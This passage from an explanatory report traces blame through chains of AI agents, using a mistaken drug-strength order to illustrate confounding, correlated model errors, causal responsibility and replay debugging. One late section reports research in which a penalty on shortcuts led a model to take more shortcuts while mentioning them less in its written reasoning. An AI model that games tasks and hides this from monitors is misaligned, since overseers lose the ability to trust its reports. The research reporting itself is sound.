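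The clinic owns the messages between its pharmacist and A, so it can check them without anyone's permission, but the distributor can't. If the clinic finds that A dropped the figure, it has little incentive to disclose it, so the distributor may have to ask for the messages during the dispute. Keeping the user's original words next to the delegated instruction, and sending both to the delegate where privacy allows, would immediately reveal such changes.

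### Legal rules for vague and detailed instructions

Lawyers dealt with misunderstood instructions long before software agents existed. In law, an agent is a person or company that acts on behalf of another, the principal, and under the principal's control. One American rule is that an agent has authority to do what it reasonably understands the principal to want when it decides how to act. The rule comes from § 2.02 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of the law, which courts often follow.

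Under the rule, if the agent knows what the principal means by a phrase, the reasonable understanding is that meaning. Otherwise, it is how a reasonable person in the agent's position would read the phrase in context. The comparison test helps only where the agent knew of no special meaning. If the clinic had once told the distributor that "the usual strength" means 1 mg/ml, that would settle the meaning even if all 20 delegates chose 10 mg/ml. If nobody had told the distributor anything, the 20 readings are useful but not decisive, because a common reading can still be careless when the stakes are high and asking is easy.

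The rule may not apply directly to the vial order. A distributor that sells goods to a clinic usually acts for itself, not as the clinic's legal agent, even if engineers call its software an "agent". In that case, a court would interpret the order as part of a contract of sale. The rule would fit better if the clinic had hired a purchasing firm to buy on its behalf and that firm ran B.

A detailed instruction raises the opposite problem, because the delegate may follow it exactly and still produce a bad result. In *United States v. Spearin* (1918), a contractor agreed to build a dry dock at the Brooklyn Navy Yard from the government's plans. He moved a section of sewer as the plans specified. About a year later, heavy rain at high tide burst the sewer and flooded the site. A connecting sewer contained a dam that the plans didn't show, and the dam had diverted extra water into the section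 he moved.

The Supreme Court held that a contractor who has to follow the owner's plans isn't responsible for the consequences of defects in them. Clauses requiring the contractor to inspect the site and check the plans didn't change this. American courts have since distinguished specifications that prescribe how to do the work from those that only set a result. The owner is normally responsible for defects in the first kind, while the contractor bears more of the risk under the second.

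*Spearin* concerns construction, and courts might not extend it to AI agents, but its reasoning applies fairly well to them. If A had told B to copy the strength from a named catalogue entry, and B had done so, the clinic would have supplied the defective specification. If A had asked only for "whatever the ward needs by Friday", the distributor would have taken on the job of finding out what the ward needed. "The usual strength" is closer to the second instruction, so *Spearin* would give the distributor little protection.

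The boundary record is good evidence of how detailed the instruction was. It is weaker evidence that B followed it, because B could have produced the same confirmation by correctly copying a wrong catalogue entry or by misreading a correct one. The distributor would need B's internal log or a dated copy of the catalogue to tell which happened. Which side has to prove it is a separate legal question. Even a contractor who followed the plans may lose protection if a defect was obvious and he didn't ask about it. An order with "1 mg/ml" in one line and "10 mg/ml" in the next would have an obvious defect, and B couldn't safely pick one without asking.

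## Causes that several hops share

In the third history of the vial order, both agents relied on a catalogue that listed the wrong strength. Suppose that A consulted it before writing to B, noticed that the entry didn't match the ward's note, and left the figure out. B's ordering tool then filled in 10 mg/ml from the same entry, as it would have done whatever A wrote. The record shows a vague request followed by a wrong reply, so the request seems to have caused the error. The clinic and the distributor could argue for months about "the usual strength" even though the wording made no difference.

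This problem is called confounding. A shared cause, here the catalogue, affects two events and makes one look like the cause of the other. A longer record can make the mistake more convincing. Suppose that the clinic has logs of 1,000 orders, and that the catalogue entry was wrong for 180 of them:

| Catalogue entry | Vague instruction | Exact instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 55 errors in 100 orders | 44 errors in 80 orders |
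| Right | 5 errors in 100 orders | 36 errors in 720 orders |
| All orders | 60 errors in 200 orders (30%) | 80 errors in 800 orders (10%) |

Whichever wording A used, B made an error in 55% of orders when the entry was wrong and 5% when it was right. But A used vague wording more often when the entry was wrong, so overall, vague orders went wrong three times as often as the rest. The boundary record contains only the figures in the bottom row.

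### What agents in a chain tend to share

One common shared cause is a retrieved document, such as the catalogue. Another is the language model, since two agents that run on the same model may misread a phrase in the same way.

An outsider may also plant false text where several agents will find it. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026), a paper on copied evidence, discusses this risk and cites work on passages that repeat one claim in different words. Such passages make the claim look independently confirmed and get past filters for near-duplicates.

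Finally, a tool or service that several agents need may fail. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that the software around the agents, rather than an agent, produced the final answer in almost half of the runs in one part of a benchmark. It warns that a method for finding culprits could score well on such runs by blaming the web-browsing agent for an error at the model's provider.

### How often models make the same mistake

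Using a different model at each hop helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. Models from the same company shared more errors than others, as did accurate models, even those from different companies.

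*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same problem. The models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a vote can't show which one.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. The correlation between the errors of a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07. Adding five small open models to a panel of six leading ones raised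 the accuracy of its majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. However, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3% by themselves.

Some of these shared errors may come from hard questions or debatable answer keys. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tried to isolate the effect of difficulty. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. When all nine models agreed, they matched that view 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have matched it 99.99% of the time. On the main dataset, difficulty explained only 7–14% of the gap in accuracy between the panel and independent judges.

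### What agreement between hops is worth

Suppose that a second agent checks B's confirmation and agrees with it. The value of this check depends on how often the two agents are wrong together. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate this as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors.

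If each agent picks the wrong one of two strengths in 8% of orders, both would be wrong in 0.64% of orders if their errors were independent, and in 4.8% if their errors had a correlation of 0.56. With that correlation, the strength would be wrong in 5.1% of the clinic's orders on which the two agreed. That is better than the 8% from B alone, but far worse than the 0.75% with independent errors.

Choosing a checker from another model family may not change much. In one of Gorbett and colleagues' comparisons, doing so lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. In another comparison, that share rose slightly.

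The clinic can catch some shared errors without knowing the right answer. It could ask both agents whether the usual strength is above 5 mg/ml, and separately whether it is 5 mg/ml or below. The correct answer to exactly one of these questions is yes, so if both agents say yes to both, they share an error. But if both consistently say that the strength is above 5 mg/ml, the test finds no error, even if they are both wrong.

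A wrong catalogue is a harder problem, because even models with unrelated weaknesses will read the same wrong entry. In *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) separately measured the effects of changing the model and changing the source. Two checks had to approve an agent's proposed action, such as restarting a job. When two different models read the same outdated source, they approved 81.7% of the unsafe proposals. When one of them read an independent source, they approved 7.3%.

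Across all the faults tested, an independent source lowered the approval rate for unsafe proposals by about 41 percentage points, and a different model lowered it by about 11. The independent source helped much less when it was also outdated. The checkers were small models, and the benefit disappeared in a separate test on financial tables, which they weren't good enough to judge. Still, the clinic would probably learn more by comparing the confirmation with the patient's prescription than by asking another model to read the catalogue.

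The record may not show whether agents that agree used separate sources. Bara proves that it is impossible in general to tell from reports alone whether they reflect independent observations or copies of one observation, since both can produce identical reports. In one experiment, agents wrote reports based on a single document, and a program combined them as if they were independent. The program's range of likely values contained the true value 94% of the time with one report, but only 26% of the time with 32 reports, because the range had become too narrow.

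A lack of objections is weak evidence too. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that in 72% of failed runs, something in the log contradicted the error before the failure. In 88% of those runs, no agent did anything about it.

### The probability that the wording caused this error

Now suppose that there is no shared cause. The clinic knows that B gets 30% of ambiguous orders wrong and 10% of exact ones, and wants to know whether the ambiguity caused this particular error. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, study a quantity called the probability of necessity, or PN. Let x mean that the instruction was ambiguous and x′ that it was exact. Let y mean that the reply was wrong and y′ that it was right. Then

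PN = P(y′ if x′ | x, y)

This is the probability that an exact instruction would have produced a right reply, given that the instruction was in fact ambiguous and the reply wrong. Nobody can observe this directly, because A sent only one version of the order. But if there is no confounding, the two error rates put limits on it:

max(0, [P(y|x) − P(y|x′)] / P(y|x)) ≤ PN ≤ min(1, P(y′|x′) / P(y|x))

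The lower limit is (30 − 10) / 30, or 67%. The upper limit is 100%, because 90 / 30 is more than 1.

A hypothetical example shows why there is a range. Of 1,000 ambiguous orders, 300 go wrong, and 100 would have gone wrong if A had written them exactly. If those 100 are all among the original 300, exact wording would have prevented the other 200 errors, or 67% of them. But if the 100 are all orders that went right with the ambiguous wording, exact wording would have prevented all 300 errors and introduced 100 new ones.

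If the error rates are 15% and 10%, the lower limit is (15 − 10) / 15, so PN is between 33% and 100%. Because this range spans 50%, it doesn't show whether the wording more likely than not caused the error.

The lower limit exceeds 50% when ambiguity more than doubles the error rate. Tian and Pearl point out that courts have often used this doubling as a criterion for legal responsibility. The criterion is cautious, because the wording may still have been the probable cause when the error rate less than doubles.

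The range would shrink to a single value if exact wording never caused an error that ambiguous wording would have avoided. PN would then equal the lower limit, 67% in the first case and 33% in the second, and the second result would favour the clinic. This assumption is risky with language models because their random draws could make an exact instruction fail on an occasion when an ambiguous one would have succeeded.

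### When a shared cause is possible

In the clinic's 1,000 orders, the error rates were also 30% and 10%, but the difference came from the catalogue. The same formula would give a PN of at least 67%, even though the wording had no effect.

An experiment could reveal the mistake. The clinic could choose the wording of some test orders at random, so that wrong catalogue entries no longer coincided with vague wording. Or it could change a step within a run, as in *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), which resamples one step and measures how the outcomes shift. If 18% of the test orders met a wrong entry, as in the log, exact wording would produce errors in

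0.18 × 55% + 0.82 × 5% = 14%

of them. That is also the overall error rate in the log.

If confounding is possible, neither the log nor the experiment puts any limits on PN by itself. Tian and Pearl show that the two together can. Let e be the error rate with exact wording in the experiment. Then

max(0, [P(y) − e] / P(x, y)) ≤ PN ≤ min(1, [1 − e − P(x′, y′)] / P(x, y))

For the clinic, P(y) and e are both 14%, so the lower limit is 0. The upper limit is still 100%, so the experiment has only removed the false minimum of 67%. If the clinic can also assume that exact wording never introduces errors, PN is exactly 0.

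Recording the catalogue entry with each order would also help. *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) shows that measuring background factors can narrow the limits. Applying the first formula separately to orders with right entries and orders with wrong ones, then combining the results, lowers the clinic's upper limit to 83%. Partial knowledge of what influences what can also narrow the limits, according to *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026).

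Combined data can also strengthen an accusation. In an invented lawsuit that Tian and Pearl describe, 1.6% of patients who received a drug in a trial died, compared with 1.4% of those who didn't. From the trial alone, the drug seems to account for only an eighth of the deaths among its users. Outside the trial, half of the patients chose the drug. Of these, 0.2% died, compared with 2.8% of the others, for an overall death rate of 1.5%. The lower limit for PN is then

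(1.5% − 1.4%) / 0.1% = 1

so everyone who chose the drug and died would have survived without it. The trial couldn't show this because it didn't reveal that terminally ill patients, when given a choice, avoided the drug.

### When two checkers approve the same error

PN uses a "but-for" test, which an event passes if the outcome would not have happened without it. The test gives an odd answer when two events would each have been enough to cause the outcome. Suppose two checking agents both approve the order for 10 mg/ml. If the distributor needs both approvals, either checker could have stopped the order, so each approval passes the test. If one approval is enough, neither checker could have stopped the order alone, so neither approval passes, even though both checkers approved a wrong order.

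Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of an "actual cause" that covers both cases. In the version that Chockler and Halpern use in *Responsibility and Blame*, an event caused an outcome if it meets four conditions:

1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. There is a possible change to other facts, or no change at all, after which undoing the event would also undo the outcome.
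3. With that change in place but the event left as it was, the outcome would still happen. This must hold even if any of the remaining facts, such as the steps between the event and the outcome, keep their actual values.
4. The event contains nothing superfluous. "The first checker approved the order on a Tuesday" is not a cause if the approval alone is.

When one approval is enough, the first checker's approval meets the second condition because, if the second checker had refused, the distributor would have placed the order only if the first checker had approved it. By the same reasoning, the second checker's approval is also a cause.

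Chockler and Halpern then define a degree of responsibility as

1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on the event.

| Distributor's rule | Does each approval pass the but-for test? | k | Responsibility of each checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both must approve | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| One approval is enough | No | 1 | 1/2 |

If there were ten checkers and one approval were enough, each would have a responsibility of 1/10. In Chockler and Halpern's example, each person who votes for the winner has a responsibility of 1/6 in an 11–0 election and 1 in a 6–5 election.

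These figures add up to 2 when both approvals are necessary, so they are not shares of the damage. The Shapley value, which divides a total among contributors, would give each checker one half under either rule. Neither formula determines joint liability, meaning whether each company can be made to pay for all of the harm.

Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which takes into account what someone knew, or should have known, before acting. They imagine ten marksmen shooting at a prisoner when only one has live bullets and nobody knows which. That marksman's degree of responsibility for the death is 1 and the others' is 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. Similarly, a checker with no reason to doubt the catalogue could have a high degree of responsibility and little blame.

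*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) later changed the definition so that an investigator may hold other facts at their actual values but may not set them to different values. Under this version, when there are two approvals and either would have been enough, the two together are the cause and each is only part of it. Halpern knows of no convincing way to prove that any definition is right, and thinks the best anyone can do is show that a definition is useful.

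### How the choice of causal model affects the verdict

A causal model lists the facts that matter and the rules that connect them. The boundary record doesn't supply this model. The record may show that both checkers approved the order before the distributor placed it, but those messages look the same whether the distributor needed one approval or two. The investigator has to learn how many it needed from the distributor's contracts or software.

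More detail about how the order went out can change the verdict again. Suppose one approval is enough and the software acts on the first to arrive, which is the first checker's. In a model that contains only the approvals and the order, both approvals are causes. If the model also includes which approval the software used, only the first checker's is a cause. In Chockler and Halpern's example, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first, but the model must include whose rock hit the bottle to show that Billy's throw wasn't a cause.

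*Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) stresses that people who make causal claims should justify their choice of model. Otherwise, a model can rule out the true cause before the investigation starts. In *CausalLoss-Fin*, Sharma (2026) simulated payment software that lost money, in some cases because of message delivery faults. One method for finding the cause could change only the steps that the software took. In all 365 cases with a delivery fault, it attributed the loss to the software, for a total of about $114,000. Correcting the steps it identified recovered none of this money. The method could not have identified the delivery faults because its model had no variable for messages.

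Including the messages was not always enough to find the cause. In 70 of the cases, two faults would each have caused the loss on its own, so repairing one at a time did not remove it. Searching for the smallest set of repairs that removed the loss found the cause in every case. Sharma planted the faults and used simple programs without random behaviour, so agents built on language models would be harder to diagnose.

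The clinic would make a similar mistake if its model contained only A's instruction and B's reply, because it could then blame either agent but not the catalogue. The distributor might propose a different model that fits the same record equally well. An expert who names a cause in such a dispute should therefore state which facts the model includes, what rules connect them, and where those rules came from.

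## What an agent's hidden state conceals, and what rerunning it can recover

In the vial order, one of the rules an expert needs is how B turns a message into a reply. We can write this as

y = f(x, s, u)

where y is the reply, x is A's message, u is the random draws, and s is the rest of B's internal state. The boundary record contains only x and y. To explain the error, an investigator has to know what y would have been if some part of s or u had been different. The most direct way to find out is replay, which means putting B back into its earlier state, changing that part, and running it again.

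### Six hidden causes of the same confirmation

Each item of internal state could have produced the confirmation of 10 mg/ml without changing a word in the record.

Many agents keep a memory of earlier sessions. Suppose that, months before the vial order, B worked for a hospital with a name similar to the clinic's and filed the hospital's note, "usually 10 mg/ml", under the clinic. B could then read its memory correctly and still get the wrong strength. Even a perfect log of the vial order would not show how the error arose, because it happened during the earlier job.

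The system prompt is the operator's standing instructions to its agent. It might tell B to choose whichever version of a product has the most stock when a customer doesn't specify one. That rule is sensible for bandages but dangerous for drugs. B would have followed its instructions, and the mistake would belong to the person who wrote them.

B may also retrieve web pages while it works. Perhaps the manufacturer's page listed the wrong standard strength when B read it on Tuesday, and the manufacturer corrected the error on Wednesday. An investigator who opens the page on Thursday will find nothing wrong.

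If the operator rents its model from another company, that company may update the model without announcing it. The update might change the model's interpretation of "usual" from the most frequent strength to the most recent one. Nobody at the distributor changed anything, and B's Agent Card still has the same version number.

A tool can return a bad result without an error message. For example, the order-history tool might time out and return the product's default entry, 10 mg/ml.

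Finally, the cause may just be an unlucky random draw. B might choose 1 mg/ml in 97 of 100 identical runs and 10 mg/ml in the other three, and the vial order came from one of those three.

| Hidden item | What might have prevented the error | What B's operator would need to have saved |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Separate notes for each customer | The notes as they stood that day, and where each came from |
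| System prompt | An exception for drugs | A dated copy of the prompt |
| Retrieved page | A second source | A copy of the page as B read it |
| Model | Tests after every update | The exact version, and continued access to it |
| Tool result | An error message from the tool | The tool's original output |
| Random draws | A check that catches rare errors | The position in the random number sequence |

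The operator could save much of the agent's hidden state by logging everything sent to the language model. The model can use a note, a prompt or a web page only if the software around it sends it the text, so the log would include all three, along with the tool results. It would not include the random draws, and might not identify the exact model version.

Such a log would be far better than the clinic's record, but it might still not show the cause. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies of agent logs and concluded that detailed logs do not necessarily provide sufficient evidence. B's operator might find the misfiled note, the instruction about stock and an outdated web page in the log. The operator would know everything B had read, but not which part made B write 10.

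### Causes and things that merely accompany a failure

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that nobody can determine what caused a failure by reading a finished transcript, because a reader can't distinguish a cause from something that happened alongside the failure. They point out that in MAST, the list of failures in multi-agent systems, poor verification is also common in runs that succeed. Finding a missing check in a failed run therefore doesn't by itself show that the missing check contributed to the failure.

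Pakhomov and Nijkamp, who work at the software company Salesforce, propose a standard for any claim that an agent failed because of something in its history. Here, "history" means the text the agent sees, such as earlier messages, notes and tool results. The standard has four steps:

1. Restore the agent and its surroundings to their state at a chosen moment.
2. Change the history shown to the agent only in the respect that the explanation names.
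3. Let the agent continue, and compare the result with runs in which the history is unchanged.
4. Measure and report how well a restored run matches the original when nobody changes anything.

They call the measurement in the last step a replay certificate. They would also accept a method that infers causes from logs if someone had validated it on cases tested by intervention.

B's operator could restore B to the moment before it chose a strength and run it 20 times with the misfiled note and 20 times without. Suppose that B chooses 10 mg/ml in 17 of the runs with the note and in one of the runs without it. The note then raises the error rate from 5% to 85%. Since the operator decided which runs had the note, a shared cause can't explain the difference, and the formula for the probability of necessity gives a lower limit of

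(85 − 5) / 85 = 94%

So the note very probably caused the error, although the figure is only an estimate from 20 runs of each kind. If B had instead chosen 10 mg/ml in 17 runs with the note and 16 without it, the note would probably have been harmless.

If the instruction about stock also led to 10 mg/ml, the operator would have to remove both the note and the instruction to see their effect, as with the paired faults in Sharma's payment software.

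### Four ways to change what the agent sees

Pakhomov and Nijkamp call a history "healed" when an error in it has been removed or corrected. They also describe three other kinds of change, for answering different questions.

The operator can keep the words the same but change who they appear to come from. "Usually 10 mg/ml" might be B's own note in one set of runs and a message from C in another. In an experiment by Kuan-Yen Chen and colleagues, cited by Pakhomov and Nijkamp, models explicitly corrected a wrong claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when the same text appeared to come from a user, a tool or a memory than when it appeared to come from their own thinking.

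The operator can also replace the history with neutral text of the same length. If B still makes the error, the content of the history did not cause it, though its length may have. Finally, the operator can insert the suspected error into a run that succeeded and see whether that run fails.

Changing the history works only if the error has not yet affected anything else. Suppose B has already placed the order for 10 mg/ml when the operator restores B and corrects the note. B would see a note about 1 mg/ml and an order for 10 mg/ml, a combination that would never have arisen if the note had been right from the start. To measure the note's full effect, the operator has to restore B to a point before the order or correct the order too.

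The work an agent leaves behind can greatly affect how well later work goes. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite *ChainSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents fixed several bugs in the same program one after another. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each fix from a correctly repaired program, but only 36.5% when they continued from their own earlier work.

### When identical snapshots behave differently

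A snapshot is a saved copy of a system's state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that restoring an exact copy is often not enough to repeat a run. They took snapshots at 24 points in tasks from AgentCE-Bench, a collection of tests for agents. They replaced the agent with a simple program that followed fixed rules, so a language model's randomness could not affect the results. The program's tools failed at random, in 5% of calls in one set of runs and 20% in the other.

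The restored snapshots were identical to the saved ones, byte for byte. But when the program continued from them, its run often differed from the original:

| How the researchers returned to the saved point | Runs that differed, 5% tool failures | Runs that differed, 20% tool failures |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated all the earlier steps | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Restored the snapshot | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
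| Restored the snapshot and the position in the random number sequence | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

A computer usually takes its "random" numbers from a long, fixed sequence determined by a number called the seed. In this case, those numbers determined when the tools failed. The original run had already used some of them when the researchers took a snapshot, but the snapshot didn't include its place in the sequence. Each restored copy therefore started again from the beginning. Its next number was probably different from the one the original run would have used next, which could change when the tools failed.

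Making several copies did not reveal the problem. Five copies restored from the same snapshot agreed at all 24 points because they all started from the same wrong state. So if B's operator restores five copies of B and they all behave alike, this doesn't prove that they are repeating what B did with the vial order. To check that, the operator has to compare them with the original run.

A similar problem appeared in a second test environment, AppWorld. Pakhomov and Nijkamp copied the old database files back, but the software kept using a newer version still in its working memory. It gave no error message, and they noticed only because they compared the data afterwards. Once they cleared the working memory, all 25 restored copies behaved identically.

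These results show that a replay can go wrong without anyone noticing, but not how often this would lead to a wrong explanation. The final grade in the main experiment was the same in every run because the program retried each failed call until it worked. A language model might have tried something else after a failed call. Nobody has measured how much such differences matter for real agents.

### One exact rerun or many approximate ones

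If the operator can restore everything, including the random draws, it can test whether this particular order would have gone right without the note by removing the note and rerunning the agent with the same draws. The answer is still imperfect, because once the edited run produces a different word, the remaining draws apply to different choices, and the result depends partly on how the software uses them.

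If the operator can't restore the random draws, it has to run B many times and compare error rates, which gives only limits on the probability of necessity.

The operator also needs enough runs to see rare errors. If B makes the mistake in 3% of identical runs, the chance that 20 reruns all go right is

0.97²⁰ ≈ 54%

An operator would need 99 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. A single rerun that gives 1 mg/ml is therefore very little evidence that B works properly.

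### How DoVer tests a diagnosis

The best-known attempt to put replay into practice is DoVer, short for "do-then-verify". Ma and colleagues built it to debug teams of agents directed by an orchestrator. It has four stages:

1. A language model divides the log of a failed run into trials, each starting when the orchestrator makes a new plan.
2. For each trial, the model proposes which step went wrong and why.
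3. It turns this hypothesis into an edit, such as a clearer instruction to another agent or a different plan.
4. The system goes back to that step, makes the edit and runs on from there. It does this three times to reduce the effect of chance.

DoVer counts a hypothesis as validated if at least two of the three reruns succeed. If fewer succeed but the agents carried out the edit in at least two reruns, the hypothesis is partially validated when those runs got clearly closer to the solution and refuted when they did not. All other cases are inconclusive.

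Ma and colleagues used GPT-4o to run the agents and propose the edits. They tested DoVer on web research tasks from AssistantBench and GAIA, and on mathematics problems from GSMPlus:

| Tasks | Edited trials | Reruns that succeeded | Validated | Partially validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA, all levels | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
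| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| GSMPlus | 198 | 49.0% | – | – | – | – |

For comparison, Ma and colleagues tried two methods of criticising and then revising the final answer. Neither repaired any of the 26 failed GAIA runs in the second row, so going back to the suspected step seems to have been important.

The refuted hypotheses show why testing is worthwhile. In one run, the agents had to find the arrival time of a train. The model's diagnosis was that the web-browsing agent had failed to find a data file. DoVer told the agent to open the file. The agent did so, but the run still failed. The agent had already opened the file in the original run, though someone who had read only the diagnosis could easily have believed it.

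Inconclusive results were common because an agent often couldn't carry out the edit. In one case, DoVer told the web-browsing agent to jump to the bottom of a page, but the agent had no tool for this and scrolled down only one screen. After the researchers added the tool and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer solved three cases that had been inconclusive.

The successes are harder to interpret. Some failed runs would have succeeded on a second attempt without any edit. If the chance of this is 20% per rerun, the chance that at least two of three succeed is

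3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ ≈ 10%

DoVer would then validate about one in ten useless edits. The agents had solved 19 of the 45 easier GAIA tasks at the first attempt, so they could probably have solved some of the 26 they failed on another attempt without an edit. Rerunning each trial from the same step without an edit would show how much of the success was luck. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also note that DoVer does not report how well its restored runs match the originals.

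Even when an edit repairs a run, the edited step may not be where the error entered. Ma and colleagues found that several different edits could each repair the same failure. In the vial order, replacing "the usual strength" with "1 mg/ml" might work whether the original problem was the misfiled note, the system prompt or the web page. The repair would show that clearer wording could have prevented the error, but not which of the three had misled B.

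Replay doesn't always add much to a careful reading of the log. In the TraceElephant tests, it improved accuracy only slightly.

### Why hosted models often cannot repeat a run

Many agents use a hosted model, which runs on the provider's computers and receives text over the internet. An agent's operator can save everything sent to the model and still be unable to reproduce its reply.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp resent identical requests, with the same seed, to a model hosted by another company, and none of the four replies they could compare matched the original. On a server they controlled, all 34 repeated calls matched. Four comparisons are very few, and the researchers could not find out why the hosted replies differed. The requests passed through an intermediate service, and the seed may have been dropped along the way.

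A model doesn't always repeat its answer when rerun, even with the temperature set to zero so that it always takes the highest-scoring word. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite Atil and colleagues (2024) for this finding, and Yuan and colleagues (2025), who traced differences to the hardware and to the number of requests a computer processes together.

These details matter because computers round numbers as they calculate, and the order of the calculation can affect the result. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. A provider's computers may add numbers in a different order depending on how many other customers are using the service at the time. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change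 whether the model writes "1" or "10" if the two have almost the same score, and every later word depends on that choice.

With a hosted model, the operator will therefore usually have to compare error rates over many runs. Pakhomov and Nijkamp suggest deciding in advance how close the restored runs must be to the live ones to count as equivalent. But the vial order happened only once, so it has no original error rate to compare with. The operator could measure the match on test orders and assume that it holds for the vial order too, but can't do even that if the provider has since withdrawn the model.

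### Who can rerun the agent

Only B's operator can restore B to its earlier state, and only if the operator saved that state. Message logs are not enough for this. For DoVer, Ma and colleagues couldn't use the published logs of failed runs and had to rerun the tasks with software that saved the state at each step. They had to build state saving into both agent systems they tested, and they expect black-box systems to need additional instrumentation.

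The clinic can only send B new messages. It could repeat "the usual strength" 100 times, but B's memory may now contain the vial order and the clinic's complaint, and the operator may have corrected the note or rewritten the system prompt. If B answered 1 mg/ml every time, the original error might have been rare, or the operator might have fixed its cause. If B kept answering 10 mg/ml, the clinic would have good evidence that B has a problem now, but the cause might have changed since the day of the order.

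The clinic therefore depends on tests run by the company it may want to hold responsible. The operator could choose which items to change, stop after a favourable result, or restore B incorrectly without noticing. The clinic can reduce this risk by asking for the results of all the runs, including those without changes, and for the measurements of how closely the reruns match live runs. The saved state may contain other customers' data that the operator can't hand over, so the clinic could also ask for a neutral expert to watch or repeat the tests.

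Rerunning an agent requires its operator to keep the state until someone discovers the error. If B overwrites its memory every night and the vials arrive on Friday, the state needed for the rerun will already be gone.

### Asking the agent why it did it

The clinic could also ask B why it chose 10 mg/ml. B might reply, "Your last order was for 10 mg/ml, so I took that to be your usual strength." But B may have based this answer on the same order and confirmation that the clinic has. If B no longer has the original note, it can't look up what it relied on. It can still give a plausible reason, which could be the same in several of the possible histories.

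The text that some models write while working out an answer is better evidence in one respect, because it was written during the event, before anyone knew that something would go wrong. But B's operator holds this text, and A2A does not require the operator to share it. The text may also omit what influenced the answer.

A training run at Google shows how a model's written reasoning can become less likely to mention what the model did. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty for taking shortcuts, or getting a good grade without properly doing the task, accidentally affected the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the answers that suggested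 shortcuts became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them unmentioned in the reasoning, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. Someone who looked only for suspicious words in the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking.

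In a similar run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the silence. But the run was small and not part of any model that Google released, so we can't use the percentages to estimate how often B's reasoning would leave something out. Even at the start, the model did not mention about one shortcut in nine.

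Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro still did better in October 2026 than any current model on CoTControl, a benchmark for this ability. More generally, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that visible reasoning is becoming less informative (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

Honest reasoning can be incomplete too. If B relied on the misfiled note, it might have written, "The clinic usually orders 10 mg/ml." That would accurately reflect what B had read but leave out that the note belonged to a hospital, which B had no way of knowing.

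The operator can test how much B's reasoning reveals by adding a note to B's memory in some runs, checking whether the note changes the strength B chooses, and counting how often the note appears in the reasoning. If the note changes the strength in 50 runs but appears in the reasoning in only 20 of them, then a note's absence from the reasoning is weak evidence that it had no influence.

Unreliable accounts can still be useful because they suggest what to test. Ma and colleagues treat every diagnosis from a log as a hypothesis, and an investigator can treat the agent's own explanation the same way. Suppose B's memory contains 40 notes about the clinic. Testing the removal of each note with 20 runs would take 800 runs. If B names one note as its reason, the operator can test that note first and will have used only 20 runs if B is wrong.

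The clinic can't run this test, but it can ask the operator for the note B named, with its date and the customer it came from. If the note belongs to the hospital, the clinic will have learned something it couldn't have learned from its own record, though it will still need the replay to know whether the note caused the error.

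## How engineers trace faults through chains of software services

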